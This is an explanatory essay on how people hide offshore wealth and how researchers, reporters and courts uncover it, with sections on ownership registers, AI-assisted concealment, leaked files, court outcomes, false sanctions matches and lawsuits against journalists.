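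The bank reported about half of the wealth it was responsible for. Another 32 per cent went unreported because of gaps in the rules. For example, a bank doesn't have to look for the people behind an "active" company, meaning one that does real business instead of just holding investments. The customer says whether the company is active, and the bank checks the answer against what it knows. Older company accounts with less than $250,000 were also exempt. The researchers thought the bank should have reported the remaining 18 per cent, but they did not have all the information it had.

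The bank itself reported only about a tenth of the wealth (half of 19 per cent), though the smaller firms may have reported some of the rest. For accounts in a person's own name, the bank reported almost everything.

The customers' reactions fit the same pattern. Company owners from countries that joined the exchange were about 10 per cent more likely than other company owners to close their accounts once the exchange was announced. People with accounts in their own names waited until three months before a reporting period began, when they were about 3 per cent more likely to close them. Over time the bank had relatively fewer individual customers whom it would have to report, but the relative number of company owners did not fall.

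The Danish and Isle of Man results may be compatible. The Danish estimate of 70 per cent is for wealth that people held in their own names. About 46 per cent of the household wealth in the Danish reports was held through companies. For that part the researchers had only indirect evidence, mainly from tax audits of holding companies, and they found no sign of a large hidden remainder. Parrinello notes, however, that Denmark and Britain could match only about 60 per cent of passive companies' accounts to their true owners. Countries that shared such figures matched between 82 and 96 per cent of accounts in a person's own name. The Isle of Man study covers a single small bank, whose clients may have been unusually keen on structures.

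Results from Denmark may not hold in countries with weaker tax offices either. Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel (2026), in *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?*, found that people in South Africa declared much more foreign income when the exchange began, but still far less than their banks reported. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, find that the amount of money offshore stayed broadly stable relative to the world economy while its location changed, with a smaller share in Switzerland and more in Asian centres, Britain and the United States. Outsiders cannot tell from these totals how much of the money is still secret, because an owner can keep money in Singapore and declare it at home.

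### Purchase rules in Britain and the United States

Some of the hidden money had gone into British property, which became a riskier place for it in 2022. The government introduced its bill for the Register of Overseas Entities on 1 March, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The bill became law about two weeks later, and the register opened on 1 August.

In *The End of Londongrad?*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) compared purchases by companies from 53 tax havens with those by companies from other foreign countries, before and after February 2022. They published their analysis plan before they looked at the later data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result.

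The chance that a haven's companies bought any property in a given month fell by 5.7 percentage points compared with the other countries. On average, each haven's companies bought 3.6 fewer properties a month, worth about £4.8 million. Across all the havens, this comes to about £5.6 billion by the end of 2023. Without Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands, the fall is only about £550 million.

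Russians had other reasons to stop buying, including sanctions and a falling rouble. To allow for this, the researchers removed the havens Russians used most from the analysis, one at a time. On most measures the fall was still statistically significant with at least ten removed, so the war alone probably does not explain it.

Most existing owners kept their properties. The number that haven companies held fell by only about 5 per cent compared with the other countries. This is partly because owners could no longer sell to avoid registering, as anyone who sold after 28 February 2022 had to register first. The small fall also fits the idea that rules deter new hiding more than old hiding.

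Collin and colleagues tested whether buyers had switched from haven companies to British ones, which are cheap and quick to set up. They drew up 12 warning signs, such as an address that many companies share or a company less than three months old, and checked whether companies with these signs had started to buy more in the areas that haven companies used to favour. One or two of their estimates show a small increase, but most show none.

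This is only moderate evidence that displacement didn't happen. A careful buyer would use a British company without the warning signs. The land data also leaves out sales between private individuals, so if Marta had bought a flat from a neighbour in her cousin's name, the study would have missed it. It also could not track buyers who went abroad, for example to Dubai.

The evidence is clearer that some owners kept their properties and hid behind somebody else. In the register, 73 per cent of the haven companies that had filed ownership details named a person as their owner, compared with 66 per cent of companies from other countries. The researchers then excluded people with an address in a tax haven, who they suspected were nominees, and people who appeared only behind a trust or nominee company. The figure for haven companies fell to 42 per cent, while the figure for the others hardly changed.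 Some of the excluded people may live in Jersey and own the property, so 42 per cent is probably too low. Even so, the havens with the fewest visible owners also tended to lose the fewest properties.

The United States had tried something similar and got a different result. From 2016, temporary orders required companies that paid cash for expensive homes in Manhattan and Miami to disclose their owners to FinCEN. Officials later extended the orders to 21 counties in all. The EU Tax Observatory's *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* summarises a study of these orders by the same three researchers. They used 39 million property sales from 2014 to 2019 to compare counties where the orders applied with counties where they did not yet apply. The orders had no overall effect on the number or value of cash purchases by companies, and there was little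 sign that buyers tried to get around them.

Company cash purchases did not fall in the targeted counties, so the orders seem to have deterred few buyers and pushed few to other channels. In terms of the model, buyers apparently did not think the chance of discovery had gone up.

Collin and colleagues suggest that this is because nobody outside government could see the American reports. FinCEN published none of them, seldom shared them with other agencies, and may not have had the staff to check them. In Britain, reporters have used the register for dozens of stories. If this explanation is right, outsiders' access to ownership records is enough to deter some hiding.

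The researchers say they cannot test this directly, and the two policies also differed in other ways. The British law covered existing owners as well as new buyers, carried a prison sentence of up to five years, and stopped companies that had not registered from obtaining legal title. It also came during a war that put Russian money in the news. In the American data, 99.5 per cent of the companies gave an American address and nothing else about their owners. If only a few of them were laundering money, a fall in their purchases would have been hard to see among so many ordinary purchases.

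### What AI offers people who hide

AI could help Marta by making it cheaper to hide or by making her less likely to be found. Some uses have been reported in real cases, while others are supported mainly by arguments about what the software should be able to do.

The most established use of AI here is to forge identity documents. In November 2024 FinCEN warned American banks that reports of suspected AI-made images and videos had increased since 2023, and that criminals were using fake documents to get past identity checks. This is fairly strong evidence that people use such forgeries to open accounts, but weaker evidence that they use them to hide who owns a company. A nominee charges little, has a real passport and, unlike an invented person, can sign papers in person and appear in court. Until recently, people in Britain could also register a company under a false name without forging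 a document. Collin and colleagues mention companies registered there in the names of Jesus Christ and Donald Duck.

A forged passport could still mislead outsiders. ICIJ's passport detector would read a good forgery as easily as a real passport. Officials can ask the supposed issuing country whether the passport exists, but reporters usually can't.

Language models can also invent histories for shell companies. These companies used to look empty because making up a website, a staff list and several years of news took weeks, but software can now do this for a thousand companies in minutes. This should weaken any search that treats a thin public presence as suspicious. The evidence is mostly indirect, since it rests on how well the models write and not on a count of companies that have done this. An invented history would still lack records kept by others, such as customs entries, court cases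 and a date of registration, and visiting the address remains as good a check as before.

More speculatively, hidden owners might use software to run a company from day to day, answering letters, paying bills and filing accounts. Fewer people would then know the company's secrets, and much of what outsiders have learned came from employees, such as the lawyer who passed on Wirecard's documents. But the software's instructions and messages would be on somebody's server, which could also expose the owner. Britain and many other countries require at least one human director, so the owner would still need a nominee. The added secrecy is a reason to expect such companies, but it doesn't show that they are common.

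People can also fill public data with false entries. Suppose an outsider searches for Marta's full name and finds one company, which is hers. If somebody registers 49 more companies under the same name, the search returns 50 and its precision falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Marta's company is still in the results, but checking them all takes 50 times as long. Software makes false entries easier to produce, and an AI agent that relies on web pages without checking them could be easier to mislead than a reporter. How much easier is uncertain, because researchers have done little testing of agents against deliberate deception.

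The last use is to watch the investigators. Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026), in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, describe leaked documents about a system called PAUK. Micord, a small company in Kazan, was building it for the unit of the Federal Security Service (FSB) that has followed opposition figures and activists. The system would collect reports from selected websites and Telegram channels. Officers could then question a chatbot, which would also search material from closed sources. Its answers could include a person's full name, date of birth, telephone number and number plate.

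Micord received FSB news briefings to train and test the system. More than 550 of the nearly 5,000 items in them came from independent Russian news outlets. An FSB official expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later. Micord stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system.

These documents are good evidence that a state wanted AI to follow the press and look people up, but only weak evidence about hidden wealth, because the FSB did not design the tool to protect anyone's assets and never got to use it. A private owner like Marta would need only a simple program that checks the news each morning for the names of her companies. It would alert her that a reporter was getting close, and she could move the shares before the next story.

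### Old records and new structures

The FSB's plans became public because hackers broke into Micord's systems in December 2025 and gave the files to a rights group, which shared them with the Russian news site IStories. IStories has also used the files for several other investigations.

The same is true of everyone whose papers have leaked, and it gives the people who search a lasting advantage, because they can reuse old leaks without persuading a new source to take a risk. The Isle of Man bank's records end in 2019, but Bomare and Collin used them in 2025 to answer a question about tax reporting that had little to do with any one customer. Bomare and Le Guern Herry needed the Panama Papers to work out who was buying London property, and Collin and colleagues used ICIJ's leak database to work out which havens Russians preferred.

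Better tools, such as ICIJ's passport detector, add to the advantage. Suppose that each new generation of tools has a 10 per cent chance of finding Marta's link to Larch in a file that has already leaked. After ten generations, the chance that at least one has found it is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though she has done nothing new. In the simple model, she should have counted that 65 per cent when she signed the papers, but few people in the 1990s could have guessed what software can read now.

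Payments on a public blockchain also stay there for anyone to analyze again, so a criminal who used a mixing service in 2019 could still be exposed if someone finds a better method of matching the service's incoming and outgoing payments.

If Marta's name is nowhere in the file, her risk is still zero after ten generations. Records also go out of date, but they can still be useful years later, for example to show what a sanctioned man used to own if he now owns nothing on paper.

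People who hide have a different advantage, because they can often study the detection methods before they choose a structure. The published rules include the $250,000 limit for older company accounts, the test for an active company, the 25 per cent threshold for ownership registers and OFAC's 50 per cent threshold. Collin and colleagues list their 12 warning signs in their paper, and matching programs such as Splink are free. Before Marta buys anything, she can search the registers for her own name, run the same matching programs that reporters use, and change the structure until nothing turns up. A reporter cannot test his search on Marta's structure, because he does not know that it exists.

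Governments also tend to announce new rules long before they take effect. By January 2026, 50 countries had agreed to exchange information on who owns property, and 75 had agreed to do the same for cryptocurrency. Parrinello expects both systems to start in 2027 and the first data to be exchanged in 2028. Owners who follow these plans therefore have about two years to rearrange their holdings, as the Isle of Man bank's company clients did when they closed their accounts early. Britain gave owners much less time in 2022, because its law passed in about two weeks and applied to sales from the day before the government introduced it.

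A structure that avoids every published warning sign takes more work to set up, because it needs its own address and its own director and must be a few years old. It also protects Marta only against tools she knows about. She cannot test Larch against a program that ICIJ keeps to itself or one that nobody has written yet, and if her agent's files leak, she cannot change what is in them.

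## What happens after outsiders name someone?

Suppose a program estimates a 90 per cent chance that the Marta in a leaked file is the Marta a reporter is investigating. The file names her beside Larch, and the reporter thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the Marta in the file is the owner rather than a nominee. The chance that the reporter's Marta owns Larch is then 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8). A newspaper that printed every claim with this probability would name the wrong owner more than a quarter of the time.

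### From a match to a claim

The reporter needs evidence about this particular Marta before printing the claim. A passport copy with her full date of birth could confirm her identity. A power of attorney or an email from her instructing the agent would show that she controls Larch. At least one piece of evidence should come from outside the leak.

The reporter also writes to Marta before publishing, sets out the claim and gives her time to answer. Her reply may end the story, for example by showing that she was born on a different day from the woman in the file or sold Larch before it bought the flat. But neither a bare denial nor silence shows whether the claim is true.

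These checks matter even when a program matches a name correctly, because the record itself may be false. In April 2016 the Swiss newspaper Le Matin Dimanche reported that Mossack Fonseca had named the Red Cross as the beneficiary of foundations that held shares in about 500 offshore companies. The Red Cross said it had known nothing about this.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) why a probability alone is a poor basis for a verdict. In his example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid, so each spectator probably did not pay. Civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not. If that probability were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. If a model flags 100 people as secret owners and is right about 60, a court that accepted its score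 as proof would find against 40 innocent people without hearing any evidence about them as individuals.

A score for Marta is harder to rely on than a DNA match, which courts already accept, even if all evidence is a matter of probability. A DNA sample comes from a trace that somebody left at the scene, and laboratories have measured how often unrelated people's profiles match. Marta's score depends on rough estimates, including a base rate that nobody knows.

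The evidence a publisher needs also depends on where the person can sue. In England, a newspaper that defends a story as true has to prove the story is substantially true. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects a newspaper that reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, which is harder to argue if it didn't ask the person for a reply. In the United States, since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Criminal prosecutors usually have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

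### Acquittals in Panama, a conviction in Cologne

On 28 June 2024 a Panamanian judge, Baloísa Marquínez, acquitted all 28 people, including Mossack Fonseca's co-founder Jürgen Mossack, on trial over companies the firm had set up. ICIJ's *Panama Papers trial concludes with all defendants absolved of money laundering charge* reports that the case concerned shell companies used in corruption scandals in Brazil and Germany. The court had heard 27 witnesses and had more than 300,000 pages on file.

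Investigators had taken much of the evidence from the law firm's servers, but they filed it on paper. According to JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in “Panama Papers” and “Car wash” cases* (2024), the judge found that investigators had not properly documented who had handled the data, and that the files lacked hash values. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one letter in the file changes the code, so anyone who knows the original hash can check that a copy is unaltered. Without the electronic evidence, the judge thought too little remained to convict anyone.

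An appeal court upheld the acquittals on 10 August 2026. Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026) reports that the appeal judges accepted that Mossack Fonseca sold companies and had a team for it, but held that this was not a crime. Witnesses had said that staff signed blank documents and skipped checks on clients, but the judges did not think this proved money laundering, because prosecutors had not shown that the founders knew the money came from corruption in Brazil.

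Some obstacles had nothing to do with the quality of the files. Carlos Barsallo, a Panamanian lawyer who used to run Transparency International's branch there, pointed out that Panama's money-laundering law does not cover misappropriation. He also said that the German scandal involving Siemens was not yet public when the firm served the clients concerned. In ICIJ's *Panama’s new president labels Panama Papers a ‘hoax’* (2024), he stresses that the case was not a verdict on the Panama Papers as a whole, although President José Raúl Mulino used the acquittals to call the investigation an international hoax.

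A German court reached a different result on a different charge, convicting Christoph Zollinger, a former partner at Mossack Fonseca, in April 2026, according to ICIJ's *Impact* page. Prosecutors in Cologne had linked him to a tax loss of about €13 million through 50 offshore companies. He denied founding a criminal organisation but admitted aiding tax evasion, according to ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers*. His admission left prosecutors with less to prove about what he knew.

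Courts also reached different outcomes in the best-known political case. The Panama Papers connected the family of Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to companies that owned flats in London. His daughter Maryam said she was only a trustee, and the family produced a deed dated 2006 to prove it. A forensic expert noticed that the deed used Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft did not release commercially until 2007. The Supreme Court removed Sharif from office in 2017, but for failing to declare a salary from a Dubai company. Another court sentenced him to ten years in prison over the flats in 2018, and the Islamabad High Court overturned that conviction in 2023.

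Civil courts need less proof than criminal courts, and can produce findings that outsiders can use. *Bahamas bank chair helped Kuwaiti official hide $31.5M in bribes* (Rowley, 2026) reports on a judgment of 5 November 2026, in which the High Court in London found that the chairman of a Bahamian bank had helped to launder a Kuwaiti official's bribes. English law protects fair and accurate reports of what a court has found, so newspapers can repeat the finding with little legal risk. But the chairman was only a witness in the case, not one of the 45 defendants.

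### The looted Modigliani

Finding an owner may settle only one question in a case. Oscar Stettiner, a Jewish art dealer, fled Paris in 1939 and left his gallery behind. A Nazi-appointed administrator sold its contents, including a Modigliani portrait, *Seated Man with a Cane*. A French judge ordered the painting's return in 1946, but Stettiner died two years later without finding it.

International Art Center, a Panamanian company, bought the painting at auction in 1996 for $3.2 million. The company tried to sell it at Sotheby's in 2008, but nobody bought it, perhaps because of gaps in its recorded history, according to The Art Newspaper (2026). When Stettiner's grandson sued, lawyers for the family of the art dealer David Nahmad said the company, not the family, owned the painting. The Panama Papers showed in 2016 that the Nahmads had controlled the company for more than 20 years.

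The judge, Joel Cohen, did not order the painting's return until April 2026. Mossack Fonseca's files could show who was behind the company, but not whether this was the painting that Stettiner had lost. ICIJ's *Judge orders Nazi-looted Modigliani linked to Panama Papers be returned to heirs* describes the other evidence, which included the 1946 French decision and a Nazi document about the seizure of Stettiner's property. Cohen ruled without a trial because he thought the defence had offered only speculation.

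In June the judge gave Nahmad 30 days to hand the painting over. Nahmad's lawyers said they would appeal. They had two witnesses who said that the looted picture was smaller and showed a man without a cane. The heir's lawyer said an appeal could take another five years (Goukassian, 2026, *Dealer David Nahmad given 30 days to return Nazi-looted Modigliani painting*), which would bring the time since the leak to 15 years.

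### What governments recovered and shareholders lost

ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion in taxes and penalties as a direct result of the Panama Papers. Sweden, France and Spain account for nearly half of it, with about $237 million, $208 million and $175 million. Sweden had reported only $19.3 million by 2021, so most of its total came later.

The true total is probably higher, because many countries do not record why they began a tax case, and the United States never gave ICIJ any figures. But journalists may not deserve credit for all of it, since some tax authorities had the leaked files themselves. ICIJ tries to exclude money that governments only hope to collect. According to ICIJ, Indian officials said they had examined $1.6 billion in undisclosed assets but collected only $17.4 million in tax.

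Tax offices have recovered money far more often than prosecutors have won convictions, partly because tax offices need less proof. In Canada, for example, a tax assessment stands unless the taxpayer shows that it is wrong. Canadian Accountant reports about 310 completed audits there and six criminal investigations, which have produced few public results.

Investors reacted much faster than either. *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2019) identified 338 listed companies from the leaked data that had used secret offshore vehicles. It then used an event study, which compares a share price after some news with what the price would probably have been without the news. If a $10 billion company's shares normally follow the market, and they fall by 1 per cent on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, the estimated loss from the news is about $200 million. The losses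 across the 338 companies totalled $174 billion, an average of about $515 million each.

This loss is more than 130 times what governments have recovered, but the two figures measure different things. A fall in share prices reflects what investors expected fines and lost tax savings, contracts and reputation to cost. It does not show that any particular company broke the law. The loss also fell on every shareholder, including pension savers who knew nothing about the offshore companies. The study found that companies also used offshore vehicles to take money from their own shareholders, so exposure may have benefited some shareholders in the long run.

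Afterwards, the companies avoided less tax and sold less in countries seen as corrupt. The size of the loss is less certain because it depends on which companies the researchers included. In an earlier draft, O'Donovan and colleagues estimated a loss of $135 billion across 397 companies.

### The wrong person

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan from a California car dealer. The dealer ran a credit check and refused to sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it instead. The credit agency TransUnion had compared his first and last names with OFAC's sanctions list and matched him to somebody else with the same names.

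TransUnion had already lost a similar case. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Sandra Cortez, whom the company had linked to Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian on the list. The women were born 27 years apart, but the program had not compared their birth dates. TransUnion was still matching on names alone when Ramirez tried to buy his car.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business. The ruling makes sense if a wrong flag does no harm until somebody acts on it. But it gives companies less reason to correct a wrong flag before then, when correcting it would be easiest.

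Banks may drop a customer without saying why. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London. The mosque then discovered that World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, had put it in a terrorism category. The entry relied on events from years earlier, when the mosque had different leaders. HSBC never said that it closed the account because of the entry. In 2017 Thomson Reuters, which owned World-Check at the time, apologised and paid £10,000 in damages. By then the mosque had had to find another bank.

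Companies that sell screening data made these errors, not reporters. But outsiders who search for names use similar lists and matching methods. Their mistakes are also harder to withdraw, because other people copy what they publish.

A correct identification can harm people too. Prosecutors in the Panama trial asked for the acquittal of three of the 28 defendants, but those three still had to wait until eight years after the leak for a verdict. Guillermina Mc Donald, who defended Mossack and most of the firm's staff, said "many lives were affected along the way", according to ABC News' *Judge acquits 28 people accused in Panama Papers case*. In *Pérez* (Escala, 2026), the lawyer Alejandro Pérez argues that somebody should pay for ten years of prosecution. The case shows how long a person can live under suspicion before a court decides. The acquittals do not show that the reporting was wrong,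 since most of it concerned who owned which company.

### Suing the people who publish

The person a reporter names may be able to sue even if the story is true. In December 2017 Appleby, the law firm at the centre of the Paradise Papers, sued the Guardian and the BBC for breach of confidence, a claim that does not require the story to be false. The parties settled in May 2018, and the two news organisations told Appleby which of its documents they might have used.

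Other claimants sue more to exhaust the publisher than to win. Lawyers call these cases SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. A reporter who wins one may still spend years and most of her savings on it. Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who reported on her government's links to companies in the Panama Papers, was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in October 2017.

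The European Union's 2024 directive on such lawsuits, which campaigners call Daphne's Law, lets a court dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early. If the defendant asks for this, the claimant has to show that the claim has substance. In abusive cases, the court can require the claimant to deposit money for the defendant's costs, order the claimant to pay those costs, and impose a penalty. EU courts must also refuse to enforce a judgment from an abusive lawsuit outside the EU, which makes it less useful to sue a European reporter in a distant country.

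Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it may not protect a reporter sued by a politician in the country where both live, unless that country has gone further than the directive requires. It does not cover criminal libel. A claim with some merit can also survive early dismissal, so getting one detail wrong leaves a reporter more exposed.

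Data protection law gives people another way to put pressure on reporters. In November 2018 Romania's data protection authority told the RISE Project, a group of investigative reporters, to explain how it had obtained documents linking Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party, to a construction company. The authority warned that it could fine the group up to €20 million. EU law requires exemptions for journalism, but each country writes its own.

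Sources usually run a greater risk than publishers. Hervé Falciani, a former employee of HSBC's Swiss bank, took the client files that later became ICIJ's Swiss Leaks. Those files and earlier reporting on them had helped France recover nearly $260 million by the end of 2022. In 2015, a Swiss court sentenced Falciani in his absence to five years in prison. Raphaël Halet was fined €1,000 after giving a journalist 16 documents from the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg about companies' tax affairs. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that his conviction violated his freedom of expression, but he had spent years in court by then.

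The Panama Papers source has never come forward and still feared for his life in 2026. Some of the pressure is now digital. According to ICIJ, Taiwanese authorities charged executives in July 2026, accusing them of helping Chinese spies target ICIJ's network.

### Is cheaper accusation a gain?

Cheaper searches let small newsrooms and campaign groups check people they could not otherwise afford to investigate. A local paper could check every councillor's name against a leak and a land register in an afternoon. Officials and large companies have chosen public roles, can afford lawyers and can answer in public, so an inquiry that finds nothing usually does them little harm. Stettiner's heirs, and the governments that recovered unpaid tax, benefited because somebody searched files that their owners wanted to keep private.

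The people most likely to suffer from weak matches tend to have common names and no lawyer, and they may not learn of the accusation until a bank or a car dealer refuses them. EU judges had a similar worry about strangers reading ownership registers.

Software has reduced the work of flagging someone much more than the work of checking the flag. Suppose a newsroom used to get 100 flags a year, 20 of them correct, and checked them all. With better software it gets 1,000, 200 of them correct, but can still check only 100. If the other 900 appear online unchecked, 720 people face a false accusation, even though the software is just as accurate as before.

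Easier searching therefore looks like a gain if flags stay private until somebody has checked them, and if publishers are liable for their mistakes. Newspapers mostly meet both conditions because claimants can find them and they have assets to lose in a libel suit. Libel law has much less effect on an anonymous account that posts a list of names, and little on a company like TransUnion while its errors stay in its own files.
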